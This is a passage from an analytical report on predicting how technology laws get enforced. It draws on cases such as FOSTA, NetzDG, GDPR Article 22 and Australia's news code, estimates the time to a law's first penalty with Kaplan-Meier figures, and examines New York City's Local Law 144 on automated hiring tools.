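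The FCA began with consumer alerts rather than those penalties. On the first day it published 146 alerts about companies that were advertising illegally, and by the end of 2023 it had published 450. An alert takes a regulator little effort and carries no fine. The FCA did not take HTX, a large crypto exchange based abroad, to the High Court over illegal advertising until October 2025, two years after the rules began.

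The FCA's warnings were therefore accurate about when it would act and which companies it would target, but they overstated how severe the first actions would be, since it prosecuted no one in the first year.

### How well do stated plans predict cases in general?

These examples come from a few well-known regulators, so they can't show how often regulators in general do what they announce. Sivan-Sevilla came closer to a systematic test by comparing data protection authorities' plans with their later enforcement. There too, plans predicted enforcement better when an authority had the means to carry them out. But the plans came from a survey, where officials may be more candid than in a speech.

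A test of speeches would need three steps:

1. Collect every statement about enforcement from many regulators and classify each as promising more, less or the same.
2. Count only the cases that regulators opened at least six months later, because earlier ones may have been in preparation when the official spoke.
3. Compare the result with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that next year's number of cases will equal last year's.

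The last step is hard to pass. Denham's "last resort" statement would have correctly predicted that the ICO would rarely fine, but so would the 16 fines in 17,300 cases that she cited. Her statement added only the assurance that the much higher maximum fine would not change how often the ICO fined. The SEC's 2025 statements would pass more easily because they correctly signalled a sharp break with the previous year.

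### How much weight to give each statement

In these cases, regulators kept promises of restraint more reliably than they carried out threats. The ICO rarely issued fines and the SEC brought fewer crypto cases, as promised, but what followed the ICO's intended fines and the FCA's talk of prison was milder than either suggested. This is probably because a regulator can be lenient by doing nothing, but needs staff, evidence and often a win in court to be strict.

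| Statement | What it predicts | How long it lasts | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| General speech | Whether cases will rise or fall, and the likely targets | Until a leader with different views arrives | Gives no numbers, and threats overstate severity |
| Formal policy | Little, unless it sets amounts or criteria | Until the regulator revises it | Allows almost any outcome |
| Warning of imminent cases | A fine or notice within months | Less than a year | Says nothing about later years |
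| Notice of an intended fine | A fine against the named company | 3 to 16 months in the British cases | Amount about twice too high, sometimes much more |
| Opened case | A penalty or settlement | Until a leader with different views arrives | A new leader may drop it |

Whether a new leader will reverse course depends largely on who appoints them. The president chooses the heads of the SEC and the CFPB, and both agencies changed direction when the White House changed parties. When a new head disagrees with the last one, the new head's first statements are therefore better evidence of future enforcement than the predecessor's unfinished cases. This applies to New York City's new commissioner, who inherited the law on automated hiring tools. The European Commission's first requests for information under the AI Act are stronger evidence than a speech but weaker than an opened case, because the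 Commission can drop them without a formal decision.

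## Does a law's purpose or ancestry show how it will be used?

A law's purpose helps a forecaster predict what form its effects will take, such as fines or private deals, but not how many cases officials will bring. Its ancestry, meaning the older law that legislators copied, is a good guide only if officials neglected that law for reasons that still apply.

### Punishing, bargaining and expressing disapproval

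Legislators pass technology laws for different reasons, and each reason should leave a different record.

| Purpose | Signs when the law passes | Record to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Punish offenders | Clear offences, an enforcer with staff, a fixed start date | Regular cases and penalties |
| Force a bargain | A harsh procedure that officials need not use, and a way to avoid it by reaching a deal | Private deals, few or no cases |
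| Express disapproval | Offences that older laws already cover, no new money | Few cases and little change in behaviour |

The idea of laws that mainly express disapproval owes much to the American political scientist Murray Edelman. In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), he argued that many regulatory laws reassure a worried but unorganised public, which then stops checking what officials do, while the organised interests those laws target keep most of what they want.

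A successful bargaining law and a purely symbolic law can both produce no cases. To tell them apart, a forecaster has to look at what companies did.

### Where to find the purpose

Legislators leave evidence of their aims in several places:

- Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of reasons at the start of an EU law. They are easy to find but vague. *The European Union general data protection regulation* calls those of the GDPR even more indeterminate than its articles.
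- Committee reports and explanatory memoranda sometimes include an estimate of how many cases the government expects.
- Exemptions show whom legislators had in mind.
- A grace period is a time after the start date when regulators do not punish breaches.
- A cure period lets a company avoid a penalty by fixing a breach after a warning. California's privacy law first gave companies 30 days, and in 2021 the attorney general reported that 75% of those warned had complied in time. Voters abolished the automatic right to a cure from 2023, a sign that they wanted more punishment.
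- Delayed start dates give companies time to prepare, and opponents time to lobby.

A delay written into the original law is a weaker sign of weak enforcement than one that legislators or ministers add later. The GDPR gave companies two years to prepare, and fines followed. Weeks before Canadians were due to gain the right to sue over spam, their government suspended it, and it had still not taken effect seven years later. The EU's postponement of some AI Act duties was also added after the law was passed.

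### Australia's news code: many deals, no designations

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code, which Parliament passed in February 2021, was meant to make Google and Facebook pay publishers for news. It works in steps:

1. The treasurer designates a platform, which brings it under the code.
2. The platform must negotiate with any registered news business that asks.
3. If they cannot agree, an arbitration panel picks one side's final offer and normally may not choose a figure in between.

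The last step discourages extreme offers. If a publisher asks for A$60 million, a platform offers A$5 million and the panel thinks A$25 million is fair, the platform wins because its offer is closer. The publisher would have won if it had asked for A$40 million. Neither side knows the panel's view in advance, so both have a reason to settle first.

Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week that February. The government then agreed to changes, including one that required the treasurer to consider whether a platform had already contributed to Australian journalism through commercial deals. A platform could therefore avoid designation by paying, and the final text made clear that the law's purpose was to force a bargain.

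No treasurer has designated a platform, so the code has produced no arbitration and no fines. But a Treasury review in 2022 counted more than 30 deals between the two companies and news businesses. The contracts are confidential, but Rod Sims, who chaired the competition regulator that designed the code, estimated that they were worth more than A$200 million a year.

The threat weakened in March 2024, when Meta, Facebook's owner, announced that it would not renew its deals, which press reports valued at about A$70 million a year. Designation was a poor response because Meta could remove news, as it had in Canada in August 2023 after Parliament there passed a similar law. In December 2024 the Australian government proposed a charge that large platforms would pay whether or not they carried news, with a reduction for those that made deals.

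Companies were paying the most under the code in 2022, but a forecaster who counted designations would have called it a failure that year. The best predictor of how long the payments would last was how much a platform would lose by dropping news.

### FOSTA: a new crime that prosecutors rarely needed

In the US, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) of 2018 made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote prostitution. The maximum sentence is 25 years in aggravated cases, in which the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly disregards sex trafficking. Supporters said the law would give law enforcement the tools to go after such websites, according to Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021).

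Their main target was Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex advertisements. Senator John McCain, a co-sponsor, said the law would ensure that companies like Backpage were "brought to justice", according to The New Republic. But federal authorities seized the site on 6 April 2018, five days before FOSTA became law. Two former Backpage executives later received ten-year sentences for conspiracy and money laundering, both offences that predate FOSTA, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported.

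FOSTA required the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to report on some of its results. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) found:

- At least 11 federal criminal cases against people who controlled such platforms from 2014 to 2020.
- One case with an aggravated FOSTA charge, against the owner of the website CityXGuide in June 2020.
- No restitution for victims by March 2021.
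- One civil claim for damages under the new provision, for $26 million, which a court dismissed.

Prosecutors had used FOSTA slightly more often than the one time usually cited. A footnote in the report mentions a 2019 case that included a charge under the basic offence, but the judge acquitted the defendant on that count before it reached the jury.

Reason (2021) counts five prosecutions of platforms before FOSTA passed and six after, a rise from about 1.2 to 2.2 a year, though the numbers are very small and three of the earlier cases concerned Backpage. Only one of the six later cases included a FOSTA charge. The stated aim of pursuing these websites was therefore a fair guide to what prosecutors did, but a poor one to whether they would use the new law.

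Justice Department officials gave GAO two reasons for the low number. The Constitution bars punishing people under a new law for conduct that predates it, so prosecutors had to wait for new offences before bringing the first cases. Prosecutors had also succeeded with racketeering and money laundering charges, which typically carry maximum sentences of 5 to 20 years. Both reasons were foreseeable in 2018. For any new offence, it helps to ask which cases prosecutors could bring only under the new law. There were few for FOSTA, although officials said its higher maximum sentence might be useful.

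Wilhan Martono, the owner of CityXGuide, faced 28 counts, according to the Department of Justice's *US v. Wilhan Martono (CityXGuide)* (2021). He pleaded guilty to two in August 2021, the first guilty plea under FOSTA. His sentence was more than eight years in prison and forfeiture of more than $15 million, the U.S. Attorney's Office (2022) announced.

#### Effects outside the criminal cases

FOSTA also affected websites through the threat of prosecution. Craigslist, the classified advertising site, closed its personal ads section two days after the Senate passed the bill. Other operators moved their websites abroad, and GAO found that this made evidence harder to collect.

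Congress also exempted some lawsuits by trafficking victims from Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for users' posts. Courts have interpreted this exception narrowly. In 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a case against Twitter, now X, over child sexual abuse material. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group that represents the plaintiffs, blames Section 230 and is continuing with other claims.

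Techdirt's *As Everyone Rushes To Change Section 230, New GAO Report Points Out* (2021) quotes a speech in which one senator predicted, before the vote on FOSTA, that the law would be ineffective and have harmful side effects, and that it might be unconstitutional. The senator was right that the new offence would see little use. The constitutional warning has not come true so far. According to Reason, a federal appeals court upheld the law in 2023 but read its ban on promoting prostitution narrowly. It is still unclear whether FOSTA reduced trafficking. Goldman's *So Many Unanswered Empirical Questions About FOSTA* highlights a research review that calls for a proper study of the law's costs and benefits, including whether trafficking merely moved to other platforms.

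Making a crime a political priority doesn't guarantee prosecutions either. The Trump administration called sex trafficking one of its top priorities, but prosecutions fell during the first half of 2026, according to a Reuters investigation in FBC News' *Trump promised a sex-trafficking crackdown* (2026). Former prosecutors, agents and victims' advocates told Reuters that staff shortages and funding cuts were among the causes.

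### Germany's NetzDG: fines for paperwork

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) looked more like a law for punishing companies. The Bundestag passed it in June 2017 to combat hate crime and other illegal content on social networks. From January 2018, large networks had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal posts within seven days. The maximum fine for a company was €50 million.

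In its bill, the government estimated about 500 fine proceedings a year. The law covered only networks with more than two million registered users in Germany, and the government expected about ten networks to meet that threshold. That works out to roughly 50 proceedings per network each year, which was reason to doubt the estimate from the start.

Very few fines followed. The best known are these:

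| Company | Year | Fine | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 2019 | €2 million | Incomplete figures in its report on complaints |
| Telegram | 2022 | €5.1 million in two fines | No proper way to report illegal posts, and no official contact in Germany |

Facebook reported about 1,700 complaints for the first half of 2018, while Twitter and YouTube each reported more than 200,000. Facebook had left out complaints that users made through its ordinary reporting tool.

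Both fines punished procedural failures, not a refusal to delete illegal posts. The law's text gave reason to expect this. Officials could fine a network only for systematic failings, not for a single wrong decision. They were also supposed to get a court to confirm that a post was illegal before relying on that, so missing paperwork was much easier to prove.

NetzDG may have been more than symbolic even though it led to few fines. Facebook employed moderators at two centres in Germany, and networks may have removed more illegal posts because they feared a fine. Public pressure or the networks' own rules could also explain any increase in removals, and the number of fines can't distinguish between these explanations. Most of NetzDG lapsed in 2024, when the DSA's rules replaced it.

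### Article 22: a dead letter that came back

An older law's record can seem a good guide to how its successor will be used. *The European Union general data protection regulation* used ancestry to predict that Article 22 of the GDPR, on fully automated decisions, would be a "dead letter".

Hoofnagle and his co-authors also reasoned from the article's wording. It covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing", and with most software a person takes the final step. Their example was credit scoring, where a score in theory only helps a manager decide whether to lend.

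None of the 294 fines in Ruohonen and Hjerppe's 2020 sample cited Article 22, which at first supported the view that the article would go unenforced. But a sample of that size can't distinguish a provision that is never enforced from one that is rarely enforced. If 1% of all fines cited the article, a random sample of 294 would still include no such fines about 5% of the time. By 2026, CMS's tracker listed 2,685 fines, 1% of which would be about 27.

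Regulators then began to use it:

- In July 2021 Italy's authority fined Foodinho, part of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million, partly because couriers had no proper way to challenge automated decisions.
- In May 2023 Berlin's authority fined a bank €300,000 because it would not explain why its software had rejected a credit card application.
- In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency.
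- In August 2026 the Dutch authority imposed its €825 million fine on Uber.

The SCHUFA ruling removed the example the prediction had relied on. A lender had refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score, and the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that people would otherwise have no protection, because the agency would make no decision and the lender would not know how the score worked.

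The ruling made Article 22 much broader, but it cannot explain the Italian and Berlin fines, which came earlier.

Fines that cite Article 22 are still rare, as Hoofnagle and his co-authors expected. Their prediction looks weaker when measured by value, because the Uber fine alone is roughly a tenth of the total fines that authorities have imposed under the GDPR, although Uber has appealed.

#### Which parts of an old record carry over

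The 1995 provision had probably gone unused because its wording was narrow and the whole Directive was weak. Ruohonen and Hjerppe call the Directive a "paper tiger". The GDPR largely kept the narrow wording but removed the weakness through higher fines and stronger regulators.

A forecaster should therefore list the reasons officials neglected the older law and cross out those the new law removes. For Article 22, the only remaining reason would have been its wording, which a court could reinterpret. A forecaster could then have justifiably predicted few fines in the early years, but not that the article would remain unenforced.

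### Reading the purpose backwards

A forecaster who labels a law's purpose after seeing how it was used can always find a label that fits, so the label predicts nothing. FOSTA can look symbolic if judged by its single aggravated charge by 2021, like a threat if judged by the closure of Craigslist's personal advertisements, and punitive if judged by Martono's sentence.

A law's supporters may also disagree about its purpose, so a forecaster can find a quotation to support almost any label. Legal provisions are better evidence than speeches. In Australia, the way to avoid designation was in the text before any company had signed a deal under the finished code. In Germany, the requirement for a court's confirmation was in the text before the first fine.

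To reduce the problem, the forecaster should write down the law's purpose and the provisions that support it before the first case, and someone who does not know the outcome should classify the law separately. The forecast should also be specific enough to be proved wrong. For Australia's code in March 2021, it could have been that Google and Facebook would sign deals with several large publishers within a year and that the treasurer would not designate either company. Either a year without deals or an early designation would have disproved the bargaining interpretation.

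## How long does a new law take to produce its first penalty?

Of twelve well-known technology laws, half produced a public penalty within 14 months of becoming enforceable, and ten did so within 27 months. Large fines usually take much longer, and some laws never lead to one.

### What counts as a first penalty

Measuring the first-penalty lag consistently takes four rules:

- The clock starts on the first day officials can penalise a breach, even if the law took effect earlier. California's privacy law applied from January 2020, but the state could enforce it only from 1 July, as Proskauer (2022), a law firm, notes.
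- The clock stops when officials announce a sum that a named or unnamed offender must pay to the state. Settlements count. Warnings, private damages and notices of intended fines do not.
- The announcement date counts, not the date when the parties signed an agreement.
- A later reduction or successful appeal does not restart the clock.

The table applies these rules and rounds the lags to whole months. A plus sign means the law had produced no such penalty by that month.

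| Law | Enforceable from | First public penalty | Lag in months | First penalty above €10 million | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 25 May 2018 | 27 September 2018 | 4 | 21 January 2019 | 8 |
| UK Online Safety Act* | 17 March 2025 | 13 October 2025 | 7 | None by end of 2025 | 9+ |
| Canada's anti-spam law | 1 July 2014 | 5 March 2015 | 8 | None by March 2025 | 129+ |
| China's privacy law* | 1 November 2021 | 21 July 2022 | 9 | Same | 9 |
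| US children's privacy law (COPPA) | 21 April 2000 | 19 April 2001 | 12 | 4 September 2019* | 232 |
| DMA* | 7 March 2024 | 23 April 2025 | 14 | Same | 14 |
| Germany's NetzDG | 1 January 2018 | 2 July 2019 | 18 | None before it lapsed in May 2024 | 76+ |
| Brazil's privacy law* | 1 August 2021 | 6 July 2023 | 23 | None by end of 2025 | 53+ |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | 1 July 2020 | 24 August 2022 | 26 | 8 May 2026 | 70 |
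| DSA* | 25 August 2023 | 5 December 2025 | 27 | Same | 27 |
| New York City's Local Law 144* | 5 July 2023 | None by end of 2025 | 30+ | None by end of 2025 | 30+ |
| US health privacy rule (HIPAA) | 14 April 2003* | 17 July 2008 | 63 | 15 October 2018* | 186 |

Dates marked with an asterisk are commonly reported but less certain than the others. Small, unannounced penalties may have come earlier, especially in China. The DSA's start date is for the largest platforms. The table omits the EU's crypto regulation because its start date varied by country.

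The HIPAA lag depends most on what counts as a penalty. On 17 July 2008 the US health department (HHS, 2008) announced that Providence Health & Services, a Seattle-based health care provider, had agreed to pay $100,000 after a breach of patients' data. The payment was legally a "resolution amount" and not a civil penalty, according to Nextgov's *HIPAA privacy and security violations cost Seattle company $100,000* (2008). If only formal penalties count, the first came in 2011, when the department fined Cignet Health, and the lag is about 94 months instead of 63.

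The lag would be much shorter if measured from the department's final rule on penalties. Managed Healthcare Executive's *HIPAA compliance must address organization oversight* (2008) puts the first payment two and a half years after that rule. The lag for the same law can therefore be 30, 63 or 94 months, depending on the starting date.

Two other first penalties also depend on the rules:

- In Canada, the CRTC (2015) gave Compu.Finder 30 days to contest its C$1.1 million penalty or pay it. The table counts this notice because, unlike a British notice of intent, it made the sum due unless the company objected.
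- In California, the attorney general had published summaries of earlier enforcement without naming the companies, according to Jones Day's *California Attorney General Signals CCPA Enforcement Priorities in $1.2 Million Sephora Settlement* (2022). The settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora was the first against a named company.

### Laws without a penalty still carry information

Nobody knows when the first penalty under Local Law 144 will come, so its lag cannot be included in an average. The lag is known only to be longer than 30 months. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored, meaning that the event had not happened when the record ended.

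Leaving out censored laws, those with no penalty yet, makes enforcement look faster than it is, because the slowest laws are the most likely to be missing. Treating 30 months as the lag has the same effect, since the true lag must be longer.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate avoids both errors. It gives the probability, S(t), that a law still has no penalty *t* months after it became enforceable:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n)

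Here *d* is the number of laws that produced their first penalty at a given time, and *n* is the number that had no penalty before that time and whose records ran at least that long. The product covers every time up to *t* at which a law produced its first penalty. A censored law counts in *n* until its record ends and never counts in *d*.

For the first penalties, the calculation begins like this:

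1. At 4 months, all twelve laws are without a penalty and one gets its first. S = 11/12, or 0.92.
2. At 7 months, eleven remain and one gets its first. S = 0.92 × 10/11, or 0.83.
3. At 8 months, ten remain and one gets its first. S = 0.83 × 9/10, or 0.75.

The estimate falls to 0.50 at 14 months, 0.25 at 26 months and 0.17 at 27 months. Local Law 144 drops out at 30 months, which leaves only HIPAA. HIPAA's payment at 63 months multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/1, reducing it to zero.

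The estimate is zero at 63 months because the table has no law with a longer record and no penalty, so the zero does not mean that every law produces a penalty by then. Australia's news bargaining code could be added, since no platform has been subject to its penalties in more than five years. Adding it as a thirteenth law raises the median lag from 14 to 18 months and the estimate at 63 months from zero to 0.12.

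This list probably makes first penalties look quicker than they are, because people who write about enforcement tend to remember laws that led to fines. Twelve laws also give an imprecise estimate. The usual 95% margin of error around the estimate of 0.50 at 14 months would run from about 0.22 to 0.78 even if these laws were a random sample, which they are not.

### Large fines take much longer

Censoring has a bigger effect on the estimated time to the first penalty above €10 million, because five of the twelve laws had not produced one when their records ended.

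| Month | Laws still without a large fine | First large fine under | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | GDPR | 11/12 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 11 | China's privacy law | 10/11 | 0.83 |
| 14 | 9 | DMA | 8/9 | 0.74 |
| 27 | 8 | DSA | 7/8 | 0.65 |
| 70 | 5 | California Consumer Privacy Act | 4/5 | 0.52 |
| 186 | 2 | HIPAA | 1/2 | 0.26 |
| 232 | 1 | COPPA | 0/1 | 0 |

The second column falls by two between months 9 and 14 because the record for the UK Online Safety Act ends in that period. It falls by three between months 27 and 70 because the records for New York City and Brazil end as well.

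An estimated 35% or so of laws would have led to a large fine within five years. Counting only the seven laws that did lead to one would give a higher figure, 57%, because four of them did so within five years.

The 35% estimate assumes that a law that drops out would have had the same chance of a large fine later as the laws that remain. That is doubtful for Canada, Brazil and New York City, where the maximum fine for a single breach is below €10 million. Without those three, the estimated share with a large fine after five years rises to 48%.

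Mondaq (2026) reports that California's $12.75 million settlement with General Motors over drivers' data was nearly five times the previous record under the law. The settlement only just crosses the €10 million threshold, as long as a euro costs less than $1.275.

The four quickest large fines came under laws that cap penalties at a share of turnover, but a high cap cannot fully explain their speed. Chinese regulators began investigating the ride-hailing company Didi in July 2021, before the country's privacy law took effect, and the fine was also based on two other laws. A forecaster should check whether a regulator already has a suitable case when a new law takes effect.

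### First GDPR fines by country

The GDPR's four-month lag is the shortest in the table, but that is how long the fastest of about thirty national authorities took. Most of the others took much longer under the same text.

The dates in the next table come from the public tracker and press releases used in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage*. The last two rows also use the EDPB's list of authorities that had imposed fines by 30 November 2019, which is based on replies from 30 authorities.

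| First recorded fine | Countries, with months since 25 May 2018 |
|---|---|
| 4 to 6 months | Austria (4), Czech Republic (5), Germany (6), Bulgaria (6) |
| 7 to 9 months | Portugal (7), Hungary (7), France (8), Malta (9) |
| 10 to 12 months | Poland (10), Italy (11), Lithuania (12), Belgium (12) |
| 13 to 15 months | Spain (13), Netherlands (13), Romania (13), Greece (14), Sweden (15), Latvia (15) |
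| Within 18 months, date unclear | Cyprus, Denmark, Norway, Slovakia |
| None after 18 months | Croatia, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Ireland, Luxembourg, Slovenia, United Kingdom |

Eight of the 30 authorities had imposed no fine after 18 months, so the Kaplan-Meier estimate S(18) is 8/30, or 0.27. The estimate equals the share of authorities still without a fine because every censored record ends on the same day. Half of the authorities had imposed a fine by month 13 at the latest.

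The number of enforcers explains much of the difference between 4 months and 13. Suppose each of 30 authorities had a 5% chance of imposing a fine in the first four months and acted independently. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. For a law with a single regulator, the experience of a typical national authority is therefore a better comparison than the GDPR's four months.

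National law slowed some authorities. Slovenia's could not yet impose GDPR fines, and Denmark's has to go through the police and the courts. In other countries, the delay came from appointing the people who would make the decisions, according to Nieman Lab's *One year in, GDPR fines haven’t hit publishers* (2019).

The time a regulator takes to issue its first penalty is a poor predictor of how much it will eventually fine. Ireland and Luxembourg had issued no GDPR fines after 18 months, but each later imposed one of the largest. A court later set aside Luxembourg's fine. Austria, the quickest in the table, started with a €300 fine against an individual.

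#### Why these dates are probably too late

Public records miss some early fines, such as Slovakia's in 2018. The EDPB's *First overview on the implementation of the GDPR* counted 11 countries that had imposed fines after about nine months, but the tracker shows fines from only eight countries in that period. Nieman Lab, using a survey by the employment law network Ius Laboris, listed 13 countries that had not issued a GDPR fine after one year. Three of them, Slovakia, the Czech Republic and Italy, had probably issued one by then. The tracker has a Czech fine of €388 from October 2018 and an Italian one from April 2019.

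Other errors make the first fine seem earlier than it was. About 110 of the 785 fines that authorities had reported to the EDPB by November 2019 were for breaches from before the GDPR applied. Nieman Lab's count includes the Dutch authority's €600,000 fine against Uber in 2018, which was for a 2016 data breach. The tracker's first Dutch entry is a fine against a hospital in June 2019.

It also lists a British action in July 2019, but that was only a notice of intent to fine British Airways. The first British fine under the GDPR, against the pharmacy supplier Doorstep Dispensaree, came in December 2019, about 19 months after the law became enforceable.

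### Where the time goes

A penalty usually requires a breach, a complaint or other lead, an investigation, a draft decision, a chance for the company to reply, and sometimes the agreement of other regulators. Each step can add months.

#### Before there is a case

Some breaches cannot happen on a law's first day. The first NetzDG fine concerned a report that Facebook published in July 2018, according to the Library of Congress's *Germany* (2019). The breach therefore took place six months into the 18 that the law took to produce a fine.

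Regulators may also choose to start with advice. In the first year of COPPA, the US Federal Trade Commission published guidelines, held seminars and emailed scores of children's websites about the rules (FTC, 2001). The FTC's case list, *Children's Privacy*, includes an action against the online toy shop Toysmart.com in July 2000, three months after the law took effect. The first civil penalties came nine months after that action, when three website operators paid a total of $100,000. A forecast of the first penalty would therefore have needed a much later date than a forecast of the first case.

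First penalties often go to simple cases. All three Austrian fines in the GDPR's first year were for illegal video surveillance, which an inspector can spot by looking at the camera. One was against a sports betting café, according to the European Commission's *Data protection rules as a trust-enabler in the EU and beyond* (2019). The Canadian case involved broken unsubscribe links and emails sent without consent.

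#### Investigation and reply

The first large EU platform cases show how long the later steps take. The dates are when the Commission opened each case, announced its preliminary findings and imposed the fine. Preliminary findings set out the suspected breach so that the company can see the evidence and respond.

| Stage | X, under the DSA | Apple, under the DMA |
|---|---|---|
| From the law's start to the opening of the case | 4 months | 1 month |
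| From the opening to the preliminary findings | 7 months | 3 months |
| From the preliminary findings to the fine | 17 months | 10 months |
| Total, from unrounded figures | 27 months | 14 months |

In both cases, more than half of the time came after the preliminary findings. By then the Commission had decided what it thought was wrong, but it still had to consider the company's defence and write a decision that could survive in court. A fine may therefore be a year or more away even after a regulator publishes preliminary findings.

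The text of the law may explain part of the difference. The DMA asks the Commission to aim for a decision within 12 months of opening a case, and Apple's took 13. The DSA has no such target, and X's case took almost 24 months. Two cases aren't enough to separate the effect of the target from that of the subject matter, but it is easy to check whether a law's text sets one.

#### Coordination between regulators

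Cross-border GDPR cases also need a lead authority. In the first nine months, authorities began 642 procedures to identify one and completed 306, according to the EDPB's overview. They had started only 45 procedures under the one-stop shop, of which 23 were in informal consultation, 16 had reached a draft decision and 6 had ended in a final decision.

The overview attributes the small number of procedures to the investigations that must come first, which follow each country's own procedural law. Slow replies between authorities were probably not the main problem, since 353 of their 444 requests to one another for help had been answered within 23 days. No dispute had yet reached the EDPB.

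France was able to fine Google without waiting for another country's regulator because Google had no lead authority at the time. If the case had gone to Ireland, the first GDPR fine above €10 million would probably have come much later.

#### Appeals

The table measures the time to the first penalty, so it doesn't include appeals, but they matter for predicting when a penalty will become final. France fined Google 8 months after the GDPR became enforceable, and the country's highest administrative court upheld the fine in June 2020, 25 months after that starting date. In Canada, the CRTC issued its notice to Compu.Finder 8 months after the Canadian law took effect, but didn't settle the company's objections until October 2017, 40 months after the law took effect.

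## What happened to New York City's law on AI in hiring?

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have automated hiring tools tested for bias. By early December 2026, 41 months after enforcement began, no penalty under it had become public. Of the twelve laws compared above, only the US health privacy rule went longer before its first penalty. The case is useful to forecasters because the law's text stayed the same while the agency enforcing it got a new head, more money and more staff.

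### What the law requires

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses statistics or AI to score, classify or recommend people for a job or a promotion. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) sets these conditions for using one:

- An independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year.
- The employer has published a summary of the results on its website.
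- The employer has told candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualities the tool will assess.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%). Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an "impact ratio" of 0.98. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 complies with Local Law 144 by publishing that number, but may be breaking other laws.

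The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts separately, so using one unaudited tool for a whole year could bring at most $546,500 in penalties. Failing to notify a candidate is a separate violation, so an employer that screened thousands of people without notice could in theory owe millions. Candidates receive none of this money, and the law gives them no new right to sue.

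The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote its detailed rules. It also handles sick leave, delivery workers' pay and consumer protection. The Council's law covered tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, but DCWP's rules narrowed this to cases where the employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

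Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties:

| Weight in the hiring decision | Employer A | Employer B |
|---|---|---|
| Software's score | 40% | 35% |
| Interview | 30% | 40% |
| Experience | 30% | 25% |
| Does the law apply? | Yes | No |

The employer decides how to weigh these factors, and outsiders can't see the weights. The definition drew many comments at a public hearing in January 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2023). The research institute Data & Society warned in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that a narrow definition could weaken the law. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, explains in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* that companies can properly say the law does not cover them if managers play the predominant role in the decision.

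### Few employers published an audit

Two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, could find published results from only five companies.

For a larger search that autumn, reported in *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices as a job applicant would. The students checked 391 employers, drawn at random from a list made up mainly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, and spent up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit.

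The other 95% had not necessarily broken the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition. It might also have sent its notices by email, which the students would not have seen because they did not apply for the jobs. The study calls this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 companies that answered a follow-up email, 23 replied that the law did not apply to them. One said it complied by not using such tools for jobs in New York City, though it used them elsewhere, so the law changed its behaviour without producing an audit to count.

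There is better evidence that some employers broke the law. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. These clients had a reason to withhold the results, since a published impact ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected candidate or a federal regulator bring a discrimination case, which could cost far more than a $1,500 fine. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, while auditors said that many tools on the market score below that. Employers with good results were probably the most willing to publish.

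Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for longer and more widely. They spent hundreds of hours on employers' and auditors' websites and compared their list with those of other researchers. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of the Fortune 500 (the largest American companies by revenue), or roughly ten companies, had an audit. They contrast this with an industry report that more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside DCWP's definition, so the gap between 2% and 98% doesn't show how many companies broke the law.

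Even 44 may be an undercount, because DCWP keeps no public collection of audits, employers often replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared while the researchers were still checking it.

### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

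The auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's helpline, with questions about hiring tools. Three quarters of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

A caller who did get through might have had little to report. According to DCWP's guide to the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), complainants should give the name and type of the tool. Candidates would normally learn about the tool from the employer's notice, so those who received no notice, which is itself a violation, are the least able to provide these details.

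Vilda Vera Mayuga, then DCWP's commissioner, told the City Council in June 2025 that the agency had not received a significant number of complaints. Lost calls can't fully explain this. If three quarters of real complaints were also lost, the true number would be four times what the agency received, which would still be small if it had received only a handful.

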